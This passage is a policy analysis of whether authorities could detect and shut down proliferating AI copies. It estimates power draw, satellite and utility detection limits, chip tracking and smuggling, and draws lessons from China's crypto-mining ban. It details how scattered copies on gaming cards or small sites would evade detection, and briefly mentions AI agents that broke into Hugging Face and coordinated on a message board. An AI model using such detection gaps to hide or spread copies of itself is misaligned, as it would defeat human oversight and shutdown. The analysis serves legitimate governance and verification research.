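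| User, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Copies, low case | Copies, middle case | Copies, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world, upper estimate | 16 million | 128 million | 13 million | 12,800 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 14 million | 1.4 million | 1,400 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 13 million | 1.3 million | 1,300 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 9.5 million | 950,000 | 950 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 8 million | 800,000 | 800 |
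| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 4.9 million | 490,000 | 490 |

The estimates for individual companies are rough. Google DeepMind's, for example, could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. The world's stock also roughly tripled in 2025, so the current numbers are higher.

In the low case, these chips could run enough copies to replace a tenth of the world's workers, but only if their owners stopped using them for nearly everything else. In the high case, they could run fewer than 13,000 copies, and harms that need millions would be impossible for years. In the low case, 1,000 copies would fit on about 125 H100s, less than a hundred-thousandth of the running stock, so the world's total supply wouldn't limit the early stages of growth. Monitoring the five leading companies wouldn't be enough to limit it either, since more than half of the hardware is elsewhere.

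Timing matters more. Suppose an authority notices a growing population when it reaches 1,000 copies and needs 30 days to identify the hardware, get a court order and switch it off. In the low case, with growth by purchase, there would be about 12,000 copies by the end of those 30 days. To keep the number below 10,000, the authority would have to notice at around 800. In the middle case, the population would grow by less than a third during the same delay. A limit on serving capacity can prevent the harms that need thousands of copies. But if copies are cheap, it works only when somebody catches the growth within the first weeks, before the AIs or their owner have moved to a site that nobody can shut down.

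## At what size a running AI becomes detectable

In the low case, an authority would have to notice a growing population of copies at around 800 to keep it below 10,000. On gaming cards, 800 copies would draw about 360 kilowatts, roughly what 280 American homes use. The same copies could run on only 100 H100 data-centre chips, which fit in a shipping container. The smallest sites that researchers can reliably find from above are about a hundred times larger than that. A site of that size could run 80,000 copies in the low case but only eight in the high case.

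### How much power the copies would draw

An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts. The first two columns of figures in the table show the low and middle cases. The last column assumes 1,000 cards per copy, the number the high case needs for speed alone. For comparison, an average American home draws about 1.3 kilowatts, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 1.9 gigawatts would supply 1.5 million homes.

| Copies | One card each | Ten cards each | 1,000 cards each |
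|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 kW (a third of a home) | 4.5 kW (three or four homes) | 450 kW (a very large shop) |
| 100 | 45 kW (a shop) | 450 kW (a very large shop) | 45 MW (a large factory) |
| 10,000 | 4.5 MW (a factory) | 45 MW (a large factory) | 4.5 GW (several power stations) |
| 1,000,000 | 450 MW (a power station) | 4.5 GW (several power stations) | 450 GW (over 200 times OpenAI's use at the end of 2025) |

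One copy could therefore use too little power to stand out on a household electricity bill, or as much as a very large shop. If the high case also needs 4,200 cards for memory, a single copy could draw up to 1.9 megawatts, though probably less, because most of the cards' arithmetic units would be idle. The table leaves out the power used by cooling and the rest of each computer.

Data-centre chips need less electricity than gaming cards for the same work. A large installation draws roughly 1 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100, and one H100 has enough memory for eight copies in the low case. Each copy would use about 0.15 kilowatts, a third of what it would use on a gaming card. An owner who bought these chips would be harder to find through electricity records but easier to find through sales records.

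### What electricity companies can see

Electricity companies know how much power each customer uses and when. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, while a site full of busy AI chips draws nearly the same amount all the time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how useful this and other signs remain as sites get smaller. The table shows the findings for three sizes.

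| Site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Other customers with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock work |

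If an AI needed 10 megawatts to run, a government could check every site that might house it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses some company-owned and Chinese sites. Sites in other industries, such as cryptocurrency mining, would also need checking. The US government's energy statistics office has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Electricity records can't distinguish a mine from an AI site, so somebody would have to visit or find other evidence.

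At 100 kilowatts, inspectors could not realistically check every candidate. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above that size, and such a load could also go unnoticed among the millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers in the United States alone. If a program screened two million of these customers and wrongly flagged 1 percent, inspectors would have to work through 20,000 false alarms, perhaps to find one real site.

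A single gaming card is even harder to detect. Running it around the clock adds about a third to an average American home's electricity use, but so might a new freezer and a heater in the garage. Ten cards would more than quadruple the home's use, which a utility could notice if it looked. Utilities have found illegal cryptocurrency miners this way.

A foreign government usually can't get these records unless the host country cooperates. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. Neither helps if a site generates its own power. As more ordinary data centres do this, a missing grid connection will become less suspicious.

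### Heat, exhaust and buildings seen from above

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the site has to remove, so cooling equipment is the best visible sign of a data centre. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have them, compared with only 3 percent of smaller ones. A 10-megawatt AI site can fit into 2,000 square metres, so a small building with a row of cooling towers is unusual enough to investigate.

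A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel. At 100 kilowatts, the air-conditioning units look like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. A drone or plane can take sharper pictures than a satellite, but the pictures would show the same ordinary equipment, and a country can refuse to let the aircraft fly over it.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit for satellite detection on a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample is small, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

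If 10 megawatts is roughly right, the number of copies that could run in a site just below the limit would be as follows.

| Hardware in the site | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 22,000 | 2,200 | 5 |
| H100s | 80,000 | 8,000 | 8 |

In the low case, satellites would find the site only after its population was large, while in the high case they could find it before it held ten copies. Better chips will raise all of these numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site could do about ten times as much computing after five years.

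Analysts who work from photographs usually look for much larger sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Signs of such a site include a large, pale, flat-roofed building, rows of backup generators, cooling fans a few feet across, and often an electrical substation. A building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Smaller data centres may occupy part of an existing building and have none of these signs.

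Photographs also can't show which chips are inside or what they are computing, but they are cheap for a government. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so at the lowest price, photographing a country the size of the United States once would cost about $150 million. Repeated photographs show construction, which takes months or years and is hard to disguise as something small. Epoch AI combines images of cooling equipment with land-use maps and gas-turbine permits, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Permits help only where builders apply for them and authorities publish them.

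A very large site may be detectable from its power plant's exhaust. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) describes how a NASA satellite tracked pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with about 770,000 chips. Emissions rose as the plant expanded and eventually far exceeded what its permit suggested. The site draws nearly a gigawatt, a hundred times the detection limit for photographs, and each satellite measurement covers an area of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. The satellite detects only the gas plant, so other evidence is needed to show that the plant is powering AI.

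### How well anyone counts the chips

A government can look for chips before they reach a building. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered site. Because inspectors would track each chip, this would still be possible as the number of chips needed to run a dangerous AI falls, although a few missing chips would then matter more.

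Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The large sites Epoch AI has identified hold only about 15 percent of the total, though it wasn't trying to find them all.

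Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after more work. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since nobody could hide more chips than are missing. If these chips were all H100s and had one owner, they could run 8 million copies in the low case and 800 in the high case. But they probably belong to many people, most of whom have nothing to hide.

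Smuggling to China tests how well a determined government can control chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and perhaps a third of China's.

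Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. In the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted the total to 530,000 to account for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of all smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

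The second method started from the Chinese market, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by how much each might sell, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves, which gave 700,000. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but both rely heavily on journalism and guesses about what journalists miss.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised quantities implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS warns that such claims are unreliable.

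Customs records can reveal a large flow of chips but not where any chip went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons.

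The size of a purchase affects who notices it. Epoch AI's list of cases runs from a student with six chips to an alleged scheme worth $2.5 billion. A broker said that a $120 million order was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's staff. In the low case, running 800 copies takes 100 H100s, fewer than the 200 or 300 that one seller in China told reporters companies typically ordered at a time. Tracking purchases can therefore detect much smaller operations than satellite images can, but a small buyer can still go unnoticed, and the number of chips to track is growing fast. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

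None of these counts includes gaming hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards, and nobody appears to keep a public register of cards or games consoles. Byrnes mentioned 130,000 RTX 4090s, but that covers only the first few months' sales of one model. In the low case, those cards alone could run 130,000 copies. Consoles sell in the tens of millions, though most have weaker chips.

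A seller might notice somebody buying 10,000 gaming cards for $20 million, but film studios, cryptocurrency miners and internet cafés also buy in bulk. A purchase of 20 cards would attract no attention.

### Network traffic and staff

Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data over cables inside the building, so an outsider sees only occasional downloads and uploads. Running an AI may produce even less traffic outside the building. A copy that writes ten tokens per second sends about 40 bytes per second, so 10,000 copies send about 3.2 megabits per second, less than many people use to stream one film. A million copies would send about 320 megabits per second, which a fast home connection can carry.

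Copies that browse the web, watch video or attack other computers would send and receive much more data. An internet provider might notice this, and so might the targets of an attack. But traffic depends heavily on what each copy does, so it is a poor measure of how many are running. A single busy copy could be more conspicuous than a thousand that only wrote text.

Witnesses are more likely to reveal a large site than a small one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers. A site with 10,000 chips needs people to install and repair equipment, and its neighbours may hear the fans. Koopmanschap and Barten expect smaller sites to leave fewer traces because fewer people work there. A person with twenty graphics cards in a spare bedroom needs no staff, and the AI copies can do the office work. The most likely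 witness is someone else in the house, who would have to know that the machine wasn't for gaming.

Workers also raise false alarms. A contractor may know that a building is full of servers but not what they compute, and a dismissed employee may have reasons to exaggerate. Their reports are most useful when investigators can check them against purchases or electricity use.

### How likely a secret data centre is to be found

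Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners weren't hiding them. Even a site with 100,000 might go undetected if its owners tried to hide it, although hiding one that large would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give an overall probability.

A secret site is often easiest to find before it starts running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a country's undersea installation of 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection completely while operating, but that satellites watching the relevant shipyards and cable-laying ships would be much more likely to find it during construction or maintenance. Repairs would be a serious obstacle, because large training runs need frequent manual work. An underground site would be much easier to maintain.

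The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked out how a deal between the United States and China might locate existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that visible data centres and sales records could account for 98.5 percent of them. Rodriguez and Cox, writing about the same plan, estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that countries could declare. Because both figures come from work on the same plan, neither is independent confirmation of the other.

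The forecasters calculate that a secret project with only the missing 1.5 percent of hardware would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which makes them less worried about it. Their calculation holds only if advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power. Companies had bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of that is 300,000, enough to run 2.4 million copies in the low case, 240,000 in the middle case and 240 in the high case. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such deals become impossible to verify once someone can train a dangerous AI on the hardware a university has.

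Nuclear inspections provide a historical comparison for these forecasts. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early international inspections focused on sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even so, every weapons programme involved was either discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This is encouraging for the high case, where a dangerous number of copies would take years to assemble and need large buildings. It is much less relevant to gaming cards, because a nuclear programme needs materials and factories that households don't have.

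Using several methods together improves the chance of detecting a large site. Suppose, for illustration, that electricity records, satellite images and purchase records each had a 50 percent chance of revealing a site, and that they failed independently. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 88 percent. If each had a 2 percent chance, as might be true of a small site, the combined chance would be only 6 percent. Real methods may fail together. For example, if a site were inside a working factory, the factory would provide an innocent explanation for both the power use and the cooling towers.

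A government also has to decide how many false alarms to accept. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about defence, describes the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow. The number each side proposed reflected how much doubt it would tolerate, and the eventual treaty didn't ban underground tests. Negotiators who wanted to cover AI sites of 100 kilowatts would face far more doubtful cases than the test-ban negotiators did.

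### Copies scattered over many places

Copies of an AI don't need to share a building. Training a large model usually takes many chips that constantly exchange results, so developers put them close together. Once the AI is trained, two copies doing different jobs need no contact, and two that cooperate can send each other text. Ord concludes that developers can spread inference over many locations more easily than training, and that monitoring large data centres will therefore become less effective as AI relies more on inference. He expects export controls, and rules that make companies identify the customers who rent their chips, to become less effective for the same reason.

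How widely an owner can scatter an AI depends on the size of one copy. In the low case, 10,000 copies could run in 10,000 homes, adding 0.45 kilowatts to each home's power use. In the middle case, each home would have ten cards running day and night, giving off as much heat as several electric heaters. In the high case, each copy would need thousands of cards working together. Home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre, so each copy would probably need its own building, drawing up to 1.9 megawatts. A hundred such buildings would be harder to find than one 190-megawatt site, because each would be too small for satellites to detect.

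Scattering would make it harder for copies to learn from one another. For a nightly merge of what they had learned, each copy might have to send its full set of parameters. At an upload speed of 100 megabits per second, this would take about 13 minutes for the low case's 10 gigabytes, over two hours for the middle case's 100 gigabytes, and three months for the high case's 100 terabytes. Sending only the changes would be faster, but nobody knows how small those would be for a brain-like AI. Copies that worked together like colleagues in different cities would only need to exchange text messages, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did on their message board.

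Security would be a bigger problem for the owner. Anyone who gets into one of the homes could copy the AI, and a machine that police seize might contain messages that lead them to other homes. Each additional home also adds to the risk of exposure through an accident, a burglary or a suspicious flatmate. Suppose each home has a 1 percent chance per year of being discovered. With 1,000 homes, the owner would expect about ten discoveries a year, and the chance of none would be about one in 23,000. The owner would lose only about 1 percent of the copies each year if those discoveries didn't expose other homes, but could hardly expect to keep the whole operation secret.

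A growing population may still be discovered late. Suppose it starts with 1,000 copies in separate homes and doubles every 200 hours (just over eight days), as in the low case when owners buy their own cards. With the same 1 percent risk per home, the authorities could expect their first discovery after about 17 days, when there would be roughly 4,000 copies. If they then needed 30 days to trace the others and switch them off, the population would grow to about 50,000 in that time.

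## What bans on cryptocurrency mining show about policing scattered computers

No government has yet had to search private homes for AI copies, but several have tried to stop cryptocurrency mining, another way to earn money from computers that their owners can scatter. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, works without a central bank. Computers around the world compete to find a number that meets a mathematical condition, and they can find it only by guessing. The owner of the winning computer adds the next batch of payments to a public ledger and receives new bitcoins. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines their machines' guesses and shares the income. Miners measure their computing power as a hashrate, the number of guesses per second, and one EH/s is 10^18 guesses per second. A guess isn't a FLOP, so we can't use a hashrate to work out how many AI copies the same machines could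 run. But the bans still test whether a state can stop profitable computing that works on almost any scale.

### How China closed its mines

According to Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, China's share of the world's hashrate fell from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, before the central government acted. Some local governments had welcomed the miners. The province of Sichuan, for example, wanted customers for summer hydropower that would otherwise go to waste.

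Caixin's *The Fall of China’s Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes how the closures spread. In February 2021, Inner Mongolia, where miners relied on coal, proposed to shut down the whole industry by the end of April. Other provinces followed. On 21 May a central government committee promised to crack down on mining and trading because of the financial risks, and in June Sichuan ordered 26 projects to close. One of them had 80,000 machines, 80 employees and 2,000 giant fans, so it was easy for officials to find.

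In September, eleven central authorities issued a joint notice that banned new projects and forbade power companies to supply miners. Local officials had a personal reason to enforce it, because preventing new mines would count in assessments of their performance on saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The notice added at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour to the price of electricity for mines that were still closing down, and Sichuan added 2 yuan to a normal commercial price of 0.6 to 0.8. Courts stopped enforcing mining contracts, and one company that sued for 5.3 million yuan of mining income lost to power cuts got nothing. However, the notice didn't make it a crime for individuals to mine.

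Investigators found small mines mainly through their internet connections. Mining machines have to stay connected to a pool, and Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) explains that investigators could trace these connections to a location and then to an electricity account. In Jiangsu province, they found about 4,500 internet addresses linked to mining, a fifth of them at public institutions. According to Huanqiu's *密织防范网络,淘汰虚拟货币“挖矿”* (January 2022), the miners at these addresses used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 2.4 kilowatts per address, which is about as much as five gaming cards use and roughly 1/4,000 of the 10-megawatt minimum for finding data centres in satellite images.

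The neighbouring province of Zhejiang identified 184 suspicious addresses at public institutions. The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021) reports that some of the miners used graphics cards. This is the closest case to a search for hidden AI on ordinary hardware, and it shows that a determined government can find small installations if their owners have to contact a known type of service.

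### Who left and who stayed

The ban was most effective against large sites. Huanqiu reports that Inner Mongolia closed 45 projects in the first nine months of 2021, which in theory would save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 17 megawatts per project. It also reports that China had closed nearly all its large mines by the end of the year.

There is good evidence that a lot of mining did stop. Anyone can estimate the network's total hashrate from how quickly miners add to the public ledger, and Caixin cites figures showing that it fell by 48 percent between 13 May and 21 June 2021. China had recently supplied 46 percent of the total, so most of its miners probably switched off, at least for a while.

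But much of the computing then moved abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the world's hashrate rose from a low of 57 EH/s on 27 June to 194 EH/s on 21 December, almost back to its level before the ban. The owner of the Sichuan mine with 80,000 machines had already sent staff to look for sites in North America and Kazakhstan, and his company bought an oilfield in Canada that might supply fuel. The mine's manager, who had no plans to move abroad, told Caixin he would buy old equipment and carry on at a smaller scale.

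CNBC found the same division across the industry in December 2021. The biggest operators had left quickly. Medium-sized ones fared worst, because their electricity use was easy to spot and so many people were selling machines that prices had collapsed. Many small operators stayed, spreading their machines across several sites or using power sources off the main grid.

But some hidden sites were large. One operator told CNBC that he had two hydropowered sites in Sichuan, of 12 and 8 megawatts. Officials had noticed suspicious activity and called the power plant, but its owner covered for him. He shut down for a few days, then started again. The authorities detected the mine but failed to control it because they relied on a supplier who preferred to keep a customer.

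### How much mining returned

The table shows estimates of China's share of bitcoin mining. Researchers at Cambridge produced the first five, and Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor, produced the last two.

| Date | China's share of the world's hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | about 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
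| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| June 2026 | 12.2% |

The fall to zero and the sudden return are both misleading. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that the data came indirectly, from mining pools. The pools recorded the internet addresses of the miners who connected to them, added up the hashrate for each country and sent Cambridge the totals. The participating pools covered only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and most had formerly been headquartered in China.

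A miner can also route a connection through another country, and the pool then records the wrong location. The Cambridge figures put Germany at 3 percent of world mining and Ireland at 2 percent, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. A slower connection reduces a miner's income, which is usually a reason to avoid such detours, but the ban gave Chinese miners a stronger reason to hide. The Cambridge researchers think many kept working in July and August while appearing to be elsewhere, and later felt safe enough to use Chinese connections again. The alternative, building hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining within a month, would have been almost impossible.

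The Cambridge figures end in January 2022. The later estimates use more kinds of evidence, including pool data, trade in mining machines and the use of particular mining software, according to Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power*. Sales also point to a real revival. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* reports that Canaan, which makes mining machines, got 2.8 percent of its revenue from China in 2022 and 30.3 percent in 2024. The revival had ordinary economic causes, including cheap electricity and a boom in data-centre building in some energy-rich provinces, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

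China's share of the network's hashrate fell, but its hashrate grew because the whole network grew so much. Its 21.1 percent share in January 2022 was about 40 EH/s, and Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put its 14.1 percent share at about 145 EH/s. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so the number of machines and their power use grew much less than the hashrate did.

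Even large changes inside China are hard to measure. In December 2025, during government inspections in the Xinjiang region, the head of a chip company wrote that the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day and that at least 400,000 machines in China had shut down. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported that several industry sources had confirmed the shutdown. But TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared mining pools and found the steepest falls at two pools that mainly serve North America, where cold weather had led to power cuts. Within days, all but about 20 EH/s had returned. Some miners in Xinjiang may have shut down during the inspections and restarted afterwards, so the pool data can't show how many miners the inspectors reached.

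A notice of 6 February 2026 kept China's ban on mining and said that remaining projects must end, according to Reed Smith's *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation*. It also barred manufacturers from selling mining machines in China, according to iTiger's *Eight Chinese Authorities Issue Enhanced Virtual Currency Regulations*. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates that China's hashrate fell about 4 percent, from 120 EH/s in March to 115 in June. The worldwide fall was larger, at 6.3 percent, so the sales ban had no obvious effect in its first months. The sales ban left existing machines in place, and its effect should be easier to see as they wear out.

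Five years after the ban, hidden mining in China still uses a lot of electricity. Harper's figures imply that 100 EH/s takes about 1.3 gigawatts, so 115 EH/s would take about 1.5 gigawatts, or more if many of the machines are old. The same electricity could power 3.3 million gaming cards, enough to run 3.3 million AI copies in the low case, 330,000 in the middle case and about 800 in the high case. The miners don't own those cards, but they have kept using this much power steadily despite a national ban in a country with an unusually powerful state.

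### Other countries

Governments elsewhere have had different aims and means of enforcement, and the table compares four of them. The figures before 2025 come from Cambridge and the later ones from Hashrate Index, so small differences between earlier and later figures mean little.

| Country | Rule | Estimated hashrate |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Higher taxes, power rationing and action against unregistered miners | 27 EH/s in October 2021, 15 in June 2026 |
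| Russia | Bans in some regions that are short of power | 9 EH/s in January 2022, 162 in June 2026 |
| Venezuela | National ban, reaffirmed in May 2026 | 5 EH/s in March 2026, 6 in June |
| Norway | Policy against new mining sites since 2025 | About 16 EH/s in both March and June 2026 |

Kazakhstan at first gained from China's ban, and by August 2021 it had 18 percent of the world's mining. Power cuts followed, and the government raised taxes and began to pursue unregistered miners. The country's hashrate has since fallen by almost half, while the world's has grown about fivefold. Power shortages caused some of that fall, but regulation also seems to have made the country much less attractive to miners. The government didn't need to find every machine, because miners could earn more elsewhere. It recently signed a decree giving miners tax exemptions, so it evidently wanted to manage the industry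 rather than end it.

Miners in Russia who face a regional ban can move to another region. The bans may protect local power grids, but Russia has still become the second-largest mining centre. Seizures there look small compared with the industry. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) lists a police raid in St Petersburg that took more than 2,700 machines. If those machines were as fast as those in the Xinjiang claim, they provided about 0.7 EH/s, or 0.4 percent of Russia's total.

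Venezuela's hashrate rose under a complete ban because the state does most of the mining, according to an industry analyst whom Philpot cites. The government pursues private miners who draw power from the residential grid, while its own mines use electricity that the grid can't carry to customers. A ban on running AI could have the same gap if the government enforcing it kept its own copies.

Norway's milder policy stops expansion and leaves existing miners alone, which is easier to enforce because a new large site needs building work and a power connection. Ethiopia did something similar when it stopped issuing permits in mid-2025, and its hashrate has fallen from a peak of about 27.5 EH/s to 23 EH/s.

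In Iran, by contrast, physical damage sharply reduced mining, which regulation often fails to do. State-linked miners there used heavily subsidised energy to earn money despite sanctions. After American and Israeli strikes damaged Iran's energy infrastructure in February 2026, the country's hashrate fell from roughly 9 EH/s to 2 and stayed there. Any AI running on the same grid would have stopped too, but so would much else that people depend on.

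### Why AI copies would be harder to price out

Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so miners gather where power is cheap, and inspectors know where to look. Philpot puts a miner's income in mid-2026 at a little over $30 a day for each thousandth of an EH/s. With machines as efficient as Harper's figures imply, a miner would earn about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour used. Sichuan's surcharge of 2 yuan (about 30 cents) per kilowatt-hour is about three times that, so a miner who paid it would lose money.

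At least in the low case, an AI copy could earn far more from the same electricity than mining does. If it earned $10 an hour on one gaming card, or about $22 per kilowatt-hour, Sichuan's surcharge would take less than 2 percent. The owner could pay ordinary household prices in any city instead of having to live near a dam. In the middle case, the surcharge would take about 14 percent. In the high case, the copy would earn only half a cent per kilowatt-hour, too little to cover its power anywhere, so its owner would need another reason to run it.

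Miners also quit when mining is unprofitable. Philpot attributes the recent worldwide decline in mining mainly to a bitcoin price about half its peak, with the least efficient machines switching off first. Low prices have therefore achieved some of what regulators wanted. Owners who rent out AI copies might also shut them down when prices fall, but a group that wants to make a weapon doesn't have to break even.

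### Why AI copies would be harder to count

A bitcoin miner has to report results to a pool or to the public network, which is how investigators in Jiangsu found sites that used as much power as a few household appliances. An AI copy doesn't have to report results. It might work for weeks without contacting anyone, or exchange messages with ordinary websites that millions of people use. The Jiangsu result therefore doesn't mean that police could find AI copies running on five gaming cards.

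The public ledger also lets anyone estimate how much mining is happening worldwide. When China closed its mines, the drop appeared within days. A government that banned unlicensed AI copies would have no such total, so it couldn't tell whether it had stopped most of them or hardly any. The confusion over Xinjiang arose even though the total was public and several pools published their own figures.

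### When moving abroad counts as success

China wanted to save electricity and reduce financial risk at home, so a mine that moved to Texas was no longer a concern. A government that feared what an AI might do would gain much less from driving its owner abroad, because a cyberattack or a pandemic can cross borders. Moving would also be easier for the AI's owner, who in the low case would only have to send a small file to a foreign data centre. Miners had to ship thousands of machines or buy new ones, which is partly why the network took six months to recover.

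The miners who left China went to countries that welcomed them or hadn't yet made rules. The same would probably happen with AI unless most countries with suitable hardware adopted similar limits.

### What the remaining fifth could do

China's share of world mining in June 2026 was about a quarter of its share in April 2021. A ban meant to save energy does well if it removes 75 or 80 percent of an activity, because every mine that closes saves some electricity. Removing 80 percent of the hidden copies of an AI might achieve much less. Suppose a ban cuts 1,000 copies to 200. If serious danger starts at 500, the ban has worked for now. But if a few copies are enough to make a weapon or break into important computers, 200 may be almost as dangerous as 1,000.

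The surviving copies could also multiply. In the low case, where the number of copies doubles every 200 hours, 200 copies would grow back to 1,000 in about 19 days. Enforcement also removes the careless first, so the people who still had copies would tend to be those best at hiding them or most determined to keep them.

On the other hand, a frightened government may be able to do more than the mining bans suggest. China didn't make it a crime for individuals to mine, and TheEnergyMag suggests that officials tolerated remote mines in Xinjiang until some operators boasted about them on social media. A government that expected mass casualties would presumably set harsher penalties, search more widely and be less forgiving of a power plant that protected its customer. It would also intrude much more on people who owned computers for innocent reasons.

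### Where AI would be easier to police

AI regulators could restrict the supply of hardware, which China neglected to do when it banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Canaan, which makes mining machines, could still earn almost a third of its revenue in China three years later. China banned sales of the machines only in 2026, when many were already in use. A government that acted earlier could have more success controlling the most advanced AI chips, because inspectors could track them from the factory.

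This advantage depends on which chips a copy needs. If it needs data-centre chips, an owner with no registered chips would have trouble replacing any that the police seized. If it runs on a gaming card, AI is harder to police than bitcoin mining, because millions of people own gaming cards to play games. Bitcoin miners now use machines that do nothing else, so owning one suggests mining.

A copy's size could also make it hard to hide. In the high case, a single copy could draw up to 1.9 megawatts, and the operator who spoke to CNBC said that anything above 1 megawatt in one place now counted as a sizeable mine in China. Each copy would then resemble the medium-sized mines that had the most trouble hiding. Some might still survive with help from a friendly power supplier, as the 12-megawatt mine did, but every additional copy would need a similar arrangement.

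## Rules aimed at running AI, tested against a cheaply trained one

Most plans for controlling AI through its hardware start with the supply of chips, unlike China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, and then limit how many chips may be kept in one place and what they may compute. Such rules would also limit how many copies of an AI somebody could run, even if they were meant mainly to control training. As of December 2026, only the rules on selling chips appear to be law. Registers of chip clusters, caps on running speed and controls built into chips are still proposals.

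### Limits on selling and renting chips

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, calls the US controls on chip sales to China "incredibly successful", though it says those companies exploit loopholes.

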